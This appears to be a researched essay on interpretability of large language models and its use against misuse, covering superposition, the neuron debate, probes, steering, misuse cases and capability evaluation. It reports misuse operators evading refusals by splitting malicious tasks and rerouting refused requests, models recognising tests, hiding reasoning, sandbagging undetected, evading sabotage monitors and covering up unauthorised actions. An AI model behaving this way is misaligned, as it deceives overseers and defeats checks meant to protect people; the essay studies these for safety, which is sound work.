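# Interpreting large language models to understand and prevent their misuse

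## Inside a language model, and what counts as misuse

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most people use them for letters, homework and software, and a few use them to break into computers or to work on weapons. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. Researchers hope it can help against misuse, because the text of a conversation sometimes shows few signs of misuse and the computation behind the reply may show more.

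### From a question to the next word

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the example question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A small program first splits the question into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. In a large model, each list has several thousand entries. At this point the list depends only on the token, so "capital" gets the same list here as it would in a sentence about investment.

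The lists now pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information between positions in the text, so the list at "Dallas" can include the fact that the question is about a state and its capital. Each layer also has a step called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on every position separately. Both steps add their results to the list instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "Austin" gets a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

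The weights are the numbers that determine how the model processes text. During training, the developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. After training, the weights are the same for every user. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, and they change with every request.

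Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from many other units and outputs one number. In work on language models, the word usually means a unit inside the MLP step. Roughly, such a neuron computes weighted sums of the numbers in its input list and passes them through a fixed function to produce its activation. Then, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, it adds one fixed list of numbers, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore ask which texts make a neuron fire, meaning which texts push its activation far from zero, and what the neuron adds when it fires, and the two answers can look quite different.

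We understand each step of this arithmetic, but according to Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components*, the puzzle is why so many simple operations together produce the behaviour that users see.

### Features and superposition

To get from "Dallas" to "Austin", the model presumably has to arrive at Texas, even if that word never appears in the text. To find this intermediate step, researchers look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. A direction is a fixed pattern across the list of numbers, such as a lot of one entry and a little less of another. The more of the pattern the activations contain, the more strongly the concept is present. Amodei reports that a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and that "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Researchers call such a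 chain a circuit.

Early work on image models found neurons that each represented a single concept, including a car detector that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. Amodei recalls that a few neurons in language models were just as clear, but the vast majority represented a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. In an example from *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Three neurons make only three pairs, so nothing is gained, but 10,000 neurons make almost 50 million. The concepts can interfere with each other, though. If a text mentions a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, and bread seems to be there too. The scheme therefore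 works only if few concepts are active at a time, which is roughly true of most text. In 2022 a study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, reproduced this sharing of neurons by unrelated concepts in models small enough to understand completely.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo the packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that expands each list of activations into a far longer list and then rebuilds the original from it. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many entries at once in the longer one. As a result, single entries tend to represent components that recur across many texts, and a good number of these are recognisable concepts. Anthropic (2023) used this method after judging that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

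Later work scaled the method up. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to label them. Such autoencoders can find subtle features, such as one for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million a few per cent of the total. The features also leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

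### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

All of that effort assumes that neurons are too tangled to study directly, an assumption several groups questioned in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. It also found small sets of neurons that handle the step from a city to its state, the same step as in the Dallas question.

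The most sweeping challenge came in October from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had worked on some of the original evidence for tangled neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread that evidence. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 work on a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. A neuron can activate strongly in either the positive or the negative direction, and each direction is called a "neuron pole". Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a recent open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and alter), roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

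On this view, much of what looked like an arbitrary mixture grew out of an earlier function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually fired on "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is imprecise. It comes from preliminary audits and depends on the activation threshold and the definition of a single function.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion paper, reports firmer measurements. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, processed text. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate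 the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. The researchers concede that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron adds as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. It adds "John" in both cases, though the two triggers are otherwise unrelated. Shone and Dunlap read such contributions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to see which concepts a model is working with partway through its layers. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making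 a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

The main reply so far is about scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) uses the same 2.9% allowance to measure how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, because the larger model has so many more neurons. The share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, which seems to favour Goodfire. Goodfire's own figure also depends partly on which neurons are counted. Its test model sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons and to one group that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left the always-on group untouched. With that group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's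 rule, not 7.8%. No one outside Goodfire has yet tested the 90% estimate.

No one outside the large laboratories knows whether the results carry over to models whose design is secret, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, an otherwise friendly response. Still, single neurons look like a much better place to start than most of the field believed in 2023. The case for superposition is weaker than it was, but a model that needs 286,000 neurons for one token could still spread a concept across many of them.

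### Reading and changing activations

Researchers usually read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier that scores them for some property, such as harmful intent. A probe has to learn the property from labelled examples, but it doesn't require anyone to have mapped the model's features first. Neurons can be used instead, which is rougher but requires no training. Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons whose firing suggested harmful text and found that they generally beat keyword search and similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

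Researchers also change activations, which is called steering. They add a direction to the residual stream to strengthen a concept, or subtract it to weaken one. The best-known demonstration is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude in which Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering is also a way to check interpretations, because turning up a correctly labelled feature should change the output in the expected way. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, the lists of numbers that single neurons add to the stream steered models about as well as directions obtained by training.

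### What counts as misuse

Misuse means a person using a model to do harm, such as attacking computers or making weapons. It differs from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Fixing misalignment would not prevent misuse, because a model that always did what its users wanted would also help users who wanted to do harm.

The fullest public record of misuse is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by the developer Anthropic. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology and conventional weapons. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't indicate how common misuse is.

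A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Claude helped fit an open-source autopilot onto a phone-class flight computer, wrote control software and ran a flight simulation. The group ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code or reviewing it. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's investigators found the group while looking into suspected weapons development. By the time the company banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

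In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts and posts for a local radio station, and to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic began its review after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

The biological case is harder to classify. In May 2026 an automated safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways relevant to how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help develop vaccines, but according to the application it would be done at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to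 Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Claude had not helped with the blocked request. Anthropic banned the operator, who returned within days. Claude later wrote much of the code that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also gave editorial help with the chikungunya research.

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm. This complicates any definition of misuse based on intent, because the developer sees the requests but has to guess at their purpose.

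### Why refusal is not enough

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this works fairly well against blunt ones. In Anthropic's report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator. The operator then split the work into pieces that looked like ordinary web development, spread some of it over later, smaller sessions, and obtained phishing pages and Windows spyware that logged keystrokes and took screenshots.

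Users can sometimes get past a model's refusal by asking again. Claude refused to produce a weekly "stability maintenance" report for a user with links to Chinese security organs, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Users can also try one of many deliberate tricks, known as jailbreaks, and Amodei points out that developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it.

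In other cases the conversation contains nothing to refuse. A China-based studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and over two weeks in April 2026 the personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the money-making scheme. Toxin research poses a more serious version of the same problem, because the compounds one scientist studies as painkillers may interest another as paralysing agents. Anthropic's biological classifier was designed to let through most of the toxin work described in the company's report, and Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably determine a user's intent in fields like this.

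People can also get around a model's refusal by using another model. The chikungunya platform sent the requests Claude refused to a competitor's model, and anyone with some skill can train an open-weight model not to refuse. Besides training a model to refuse, a developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, monitor conversations as they happen, and restrict who gets access to the most capable systems.

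## Why researchers want understanding to keep up with use

Developers can filter training data, monitor conversations and restrict access without knowing how their models produce answers. In April 2025, Amodei argued that they still need to understand this, and need to do so before models become much more powerful.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei wrote for a general audience and did not number the steps, but the argument rests on five premises:

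1. Developers grow their models instead of designing them. They choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but they do not plan the mechanisms that form inside.
2. Because nobody can read those mechanisms in detail, developers can find a jailbreak only by trying it.
3. For the same reason, nobody can list a model's dangerous knowledge or be sure that the model will not reveal it.
4. Nobody can rule out other failures either, including harmful tendencies that training produced by accident, such as deceiving people or seeking power.
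5. Models are becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to understand them.

Amodei concludes that companies, universities and governments should do much more to speed up interpretability research, so that it matures in time to be useful. The premises about jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge concern misuse, and the premise about accidental tendencies concerns misalignment. The claims about growth and pace apply to both.

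The essay compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the water, sunlight and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. By contrast, when ordinary software has a feature, such as a delivery app's option to tip the driver, somebody wrote the code for it, and other people can read that code.

A developer who searches for jailbreaks by trial and error could fix a thousand and still not know whether ten remain or ten thousand. Similarly, if testers ask a model how to make a weapon and get a useless answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or they may have asked in the wrong way. Amodei suggests that looking inside a model might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge the model has. His essay gives no method for either. The one practical trial it describes was about misalignment. A team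 deliberately trained a flaw into a model, and some of the investigators who found it had used interpretability tools.

On misalignment, Amodei argues that conversation is a poor test for deceit. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but is unreliable. He conceded that in early 2025 nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving or seeking power in real situations, and he sympathised with people who found the theoretical case unconvincing. That concession is now out of date, because Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other systems have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow.

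### The goal for 2027

Amodei hopes that developers will eventually have an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of problems in a leading model. It would look for tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and the model's general strengths and limits. A developer would scan the model, retrain it to fix the problems found, and scan it again.

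In the essay, Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If these estimates are right, the full scan would come roughly three to nine years after the systems for which it matters most.

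To bring the scan forward, Amodei asks rival companies to invest more and invites academics and neuroscientists into the field, since much of the work doesn't need huge amounts of computing power. He also argues that US controls on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could "spend" part of it on interpretability, though even a full two years would not cover a three-year gap.

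Amodei does not want governments to mandate scans yet, because nobody knows what such a law should require. He favours requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He acknowledges that Anthropic has a commercial interest in interpretability, which it hopes to sell to industries that must explain their decisions, such as mortgage lending.

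### How fast use and capability are growing

AI use at work is widespread but still fairly light. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Use at work is rising gradually, and that alone would not justify much talk of a race.

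These surveys are also a poor measure of misuse. One group using a model to write guidance software for a rocket matters more than a great many people using one to draft emails, and neither survey would detect that group. The help models can give such a group is more important than the number of offices with a subscription.

Capability has grown much faster than adoption. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months,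 which would mean growth of about tenfold in a year. The tasks largely involve software, and a model that completes a task half the time is not yet dependable. But software is the relevant skill for attacking computers, and an attacker can try again after a failure.

Developers' own reports support this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is the company's first model to reach the cybersecurity capability level it classes as critical. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them against a wide range of well-defended targets, without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Fable and Mythos are the same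 underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open only to organisations that apply for access.

AI also speeds up AI development. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a METR estimate that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast.

Understanding, the other side of Amodei's comparison, is much harder to measure because it has no agreed equivalent of a time horizon. Anthropic's 30 million features were an advance, but nobody can convert that count into a probability of spotting a jailbreak. Faster AI research may also help interpretability, since AI agents now do work that people once did by hand, such as labelling neurons. So the evidence for rapid growth in capability is strong, but the claim that understanding is falling behind rests mostly on the judgement of people in the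 field. Two of the largest teams have since changed their goals because of a similar judgement.

### Kapoor's objection

Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher at Princeton University, doubts that safety depends on seeing inside a model. In a mid-2025 interview with VentureBeat, a technology news site, he warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. We judge most technologies instead by whether they perform reliably under real conditions.

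Kapoor considers interpretability valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Many of the most effective safeguards, such as filters that check a reply after the model has written it, work without examining the model's internals. Kapoor also distinguishes a model's capability from its power. Even a very capable model can affect the world only through the interfaces people give it, so people can limit what it does without being able to explain how it works.

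Amodei's essay gives this some support in a footnote, which lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, and sometimes manage to control, including economies and the development of the human brain. Governments, for example, set budgets without being able to explain every price.

The comparison with other technologies is weaker when someone is trying to make the system fail. Engineers can test a bridge under the loads it is likely to carry, but a user who wants help with a weapon chooses the conditions and can keep changing them until something works. A model's good record with ordinary users is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle this one. Interpretability isn't necessarily the remedy, though, because better filters might be enough and looking inside a model will not reveal what the user intends. For misuse, I think the arguments for and against needing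 understanding to keep up with use are about equally strong.

Kapoor's standard runs into a different problem with misalignment, because a model may behave reliably only while someone is testing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Lindsey's team at Anthropic then steered the model away from recognising tests, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

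Nanda and colleagues point out that steering can have side effects, so it is hard to verify that such a change comes from the model no longer recognising the test. But the 0% clearly did not measure reliable performance, and Anthropic needed access to the model's activations to get a better measure.

### Written reasoning as evidence

An alternative to reading a model's activations is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that leading models now write out before they answer. A second model can check this text for signs of trouble. Researchers call this a black-box method because it uses only the model's text, while white-box methods also use the weights or activations. White-box methods would be much less necessary if the chain of thought were a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

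A model's written reasoning has never been a complete record of its thinking, and it seems to be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is a natural result of greater capability, since a stronger model can do more of a problem within its layers before it writes anything. The trend had begun before this model. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic noted that the model did not always put into words its awareness that someone was testing or grading it.

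OpenAI has published more detail about the same problem. It defines "monitorability" as how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour from what a model writes, and found that Astra's was lower than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, which The Stack quoted in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths".

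Astra can control the contents of its chain of thought better than Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, Astra underperformed on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. This suggests that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because harder tasks would require the model to write down more of its reasoning. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour. I think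 this is a real improvement, though fewer flags are slightly less reassuring in a model that is better at avoiding them.

OpenAI still wants to preserve the chain of thought as evidence, but concludes that developers also need other ways to audit models. This is a good reply to Kapoor on misalignment but a weaker one on misuse, because a monitor can still read the user's request and the model's answer even if the reasoning in between has become terse. White-box monitors also don't become reliable just because the chain of thought becomes less informative. Developers still have to judge them by their results, and Lindsey lists evaluating them among the urgent tasks, alongside improving and deploying them.

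### Google DeepMind's change of aim

Amodei hoped for a scan that could find most kinds of problem, but one of the largest interpretability teams, led by Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, has stopped working towards anything so complete. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer models, much as a programmer might reconstruct a finished program's source code. On 1 December 2025 it announced that over the previous year it had moved from that ambition to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now picks specific problems that it thinks must be solved for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) to go well, and uses whatever method works, whether or not the method explains the model.

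Nanda and colleagues give disappointment as one reason. Progress towards full reverse-engineering had been slower than they hoped, in their own work and in other people's. They name several obstacles:

- Superposition may spread a single concept across several layers as well as several neurons.
- Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations with a significant error that shows no sign of going away.
- Models repair themselves, in the sense that when researchers disable one part, other parts can make up for it, so the experiment doesn't cleanly reveal what the disabled part did.
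- Models now work over many steps and call outside tools, so there is much more to explain than the choice of one word.

The other reason is more hopeful, as partial understanding has already been useful in studying how models behave. Newer models do things that are worth investigating now, such as recognising tests or exploiting loopholes in a task. Researchers have also got better at deliberately training such behaviour into a model, so that they know in advance what an investigation should find.

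The team's experience with sparse autoencoders did a lot to change its mind. It spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features. Nanda and colleagues now regard this as a serious tactical mistake, because nobody could say what a smaller reconstruction error would let a researcher do. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders did prove good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

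The team's new rule is therefore to test every idea on a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. In one example directly relevant to misuse, the team suggests testing whether a technique can extract hidden knowledge by trying it on harmful knowledge in a model with good refusal training. A known weakness of the rule is that researchers can improve at the proxy task without making progress on the real goal. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", but miss real strategic deception.

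The team also tries the simplest method first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and moves to more complex methods only when that fails. For Sonnet 4.5, the best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not do better despite years of work on them.

The team gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as its goal and stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues do not ask everyone else to do the same. They call full reverse-engineering one bet among several and cannot rule out that it will succeed with time and money. The interviewer Robert Wiblin put Nanda's view more bluntly, writing that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

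One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the new approach, arguing that asking how research will pay off within ten years steers people away from the discoveries that matter most. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, least of all before they had them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

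The 2026 studies of single neurons give the first commenter some support. They came from the kind of basic research that the DeepMind team had made less central, and they suggest that superposition may be a smaller obstacle than the team thought. But they do little to address self-repair or agents that work for hours with outside tools, so I doubt they would have changed the team's decision.

### Anthropic's change of aim

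A year later, in an update of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities shifted substantially over the previous year. Its main project had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how they interact to produce behaviour. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing what a model is doing at different levels of detail.

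Nanda's team stressed slow progress, while Lindsey begins with Anthropic's growing need for interpretability. The company needs it to catch misaligned behaviour during training and in use, and to predict how training will shape future models. The decline of written reasoning makes this need more urgent. Incidents involving real systems have also created a need to establish why a model acted as it did.

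The team no longer makes full decomposition its central goal, but the company has not abandoned that kind of work. Its researchers published their study of single neurons only weeks earlier. The team also still does basic science on how models think and generalise. Anthropic now has a method that trains Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, without cataloguing components one by one. A fluent translation could be wrong, and a reader might not notice.

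The new priorities are hard to reconcile with the scan that Amodei described. A team can investigate one incident, or build a monitor for one kind of behaviour, while most of the model remains unexplained. But blocking every jailbreak and listing all of a model's dangerous knowledge would require explaining nearly all of the model, and neither team now puts that first. Lindsey's reasons are also mainly about misalignment. The work may still help prevent misuse, because researchers can use a probe to look for a harmful request as easily as for a deceptive answer.

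### The US research programme

The US government is also interested in interpretability, especially for AI agents. AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA (the Defense Department's research agency), the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, AI Forge identifies interpretability as one of three priorities in AI research. It highlights "auditable autonomy" and control while a system is running, meaning that people should be able to check what an agent is doing and step in before it finishes.

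Yang doubts that current methods can deliver this. Most of them explain a model from the outside after it has produced its output, and Yang argues that they are much better at explaining a model than at correcting it. Yang cites Basu and colleagues, who found a large gap between what a model represented internally and what it wrote, and could not reliably close it by steering. Yang also complains that developers usually discard interpretability tools at deployment, though this is less true now that some companies run probes on live conversations.

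Yang would build readable checkpoints into the model itself, while the rest of the computation could stay opaque. For example, when an agent handled a customer's refund request, the amount would appear at a checkpoint as an explicit value, which a person or a program could inspect and change before the agent continued.

A general-purpose model would need a vocabulary of explicit concepts broad enough to cover almost any subject. Yang cites the Cyc project, which began in the 1980s, as a sign of how hard it is to write such a vocabulary by hand, and hopes to assemble one from existing systems instead. Most existing models of this kind have only a small neural network and handle a single type of task, so nobody yet knows whether the idea would work in a model like Claude or ChatGPT.

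## Measuring what harmful help a model could give

Before releasing a model, a developer has to estimate how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm. The estimate affects who gets access and which safeguards the developer adds, according to GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice. Most of this testing is black-box, meaning that testers give the model tasks and score the results. White-box methods, which examine the model's internals, become useful mainly when testers suspect that the model can do more than its scores show.

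### The order of an assessment

Testers begin by naming a harmful task and the person who might attempt it. They can divide a task like "reconstructing a known virus from its genetic sequence" into steps, but "making a biological weapon" is too vague to score. They also have to specify whether the person is a novice or a trained virologist, because the two would need different help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that most developers' safety policies describe in advance how capable a model would have to be before it needed stronger safeguards. Developers compare their test results with that threshold.

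Testers then work out what the same person could do without the model. Researchers call the difference "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as the gain in human capability from access to AI. The usual comparison is with someone who has only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that made this comparison for GPT-4 with 100 people. The model made people's answers about creating biological threats at most slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

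An attacker who cannot get the newest model may still be able to use a slightly older one, so some developers compare their new model with an older one instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an open model already available, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, so the trial could hardly have shown a difference in either direction. Even with more participants, if each new model gives only slightly more help than the one before, every release can pass this kind of comparison while the total help available keeps growing.

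Evaluators can test the model itself by setting it exam questions, giving it a simulated computer network to break into, or watching people work with it. A model can fail a test of something it is able to do, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as a lower bound on ability. Safeguards therefore have to cover more than the model has demonstrated, but developers don't know how much more. Evaluators have to estimate how far a score might understate the model's ability, and then combine often conflicting results into one judgement.

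### Claude Mythos Preview as a worked case

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it gave it to selected organisations to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June.

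Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, began by separating two skills that an attacker needs. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means working out how to use a known weakness to do something unauthorised. Epoch AI used the trend set by earlier models as its baseline and did not specify an attacker, so its review measures how much the available tools had improved rather than how much a given person would gain from them.

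For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index also helps explain the sceptics' view. Some of them had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was about equally good, and models already scored so high on several older tests that a better one had little room to improve.

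A newer test, ExploitGym, left more room for scores to rise. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities, and a model solves each one by using it to run code of its choice on the target. The test's developers estimated that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow this, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score.

The number of attempts matters too. Most of the benchmarks score a single attempt, but one of Anthropic's allows eight and one of OpenAI's allows sixteen. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, while no other model completed it. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. Epoch AI could not include the result in its index because AISI had not published an average score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reached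 a similar overall conclusion, reporting continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

Vulnerability discovery was harder to judge because models already scored close to the maximum on every public test of it. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on searching. The code library curl was a better comparison because other AI tools had already scanned it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in discovery was probably more that it raised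 fewer false alarms and ranked its findings better.

None of this required access to the model's activations, and they would not have settled the main remaining doubt, which was about how much money was spent on the search.

### Refusals and weak prompting

The most obvious reason for a low score is that the model refused to answer. A refusal is weak evidence that the model couldn't help a determined user, who may get round it. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version of the model without its safeguards, or by training the refusals away. A white-box tester could in principle steer the model away from refusing instead, but this adds little for a developer who can switch the safeguards off.

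A model may also fail because the tester wrote a poor prompt, allowed too little computing time or left out a necessary tool. The black-box remedies are better prompts, more attempts and further training on the task. Bringing out a model's full ability this way is called elicitation. It can raise scores substantially even when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained a small, ordinary Llama model on one worked answer to a programming problem. Its score on a separate set of reasoning questions rose by 10 percentage points, the same gain as from training it on one of those questions.

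Prompting was much less predictable. The researchers tried sixteen system prompts, including some that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses. Apparently irrelevant prompts often raised scores as much as sensible ones, and different models responded to different prompts. A tester who tries only two or three could easily miss the one that works. White-box methods help least here, because a badly prompted model isn't suppressing anything that a probe could detect.

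### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it performs worse on a test than it could. This matters for misuse even if the model has no aims of its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that a malicious developer could train a model to hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. An honest developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, through unlearning that hides knowledge without removing it, or through training that leads the model to fail without saying so instead of openly refusing.

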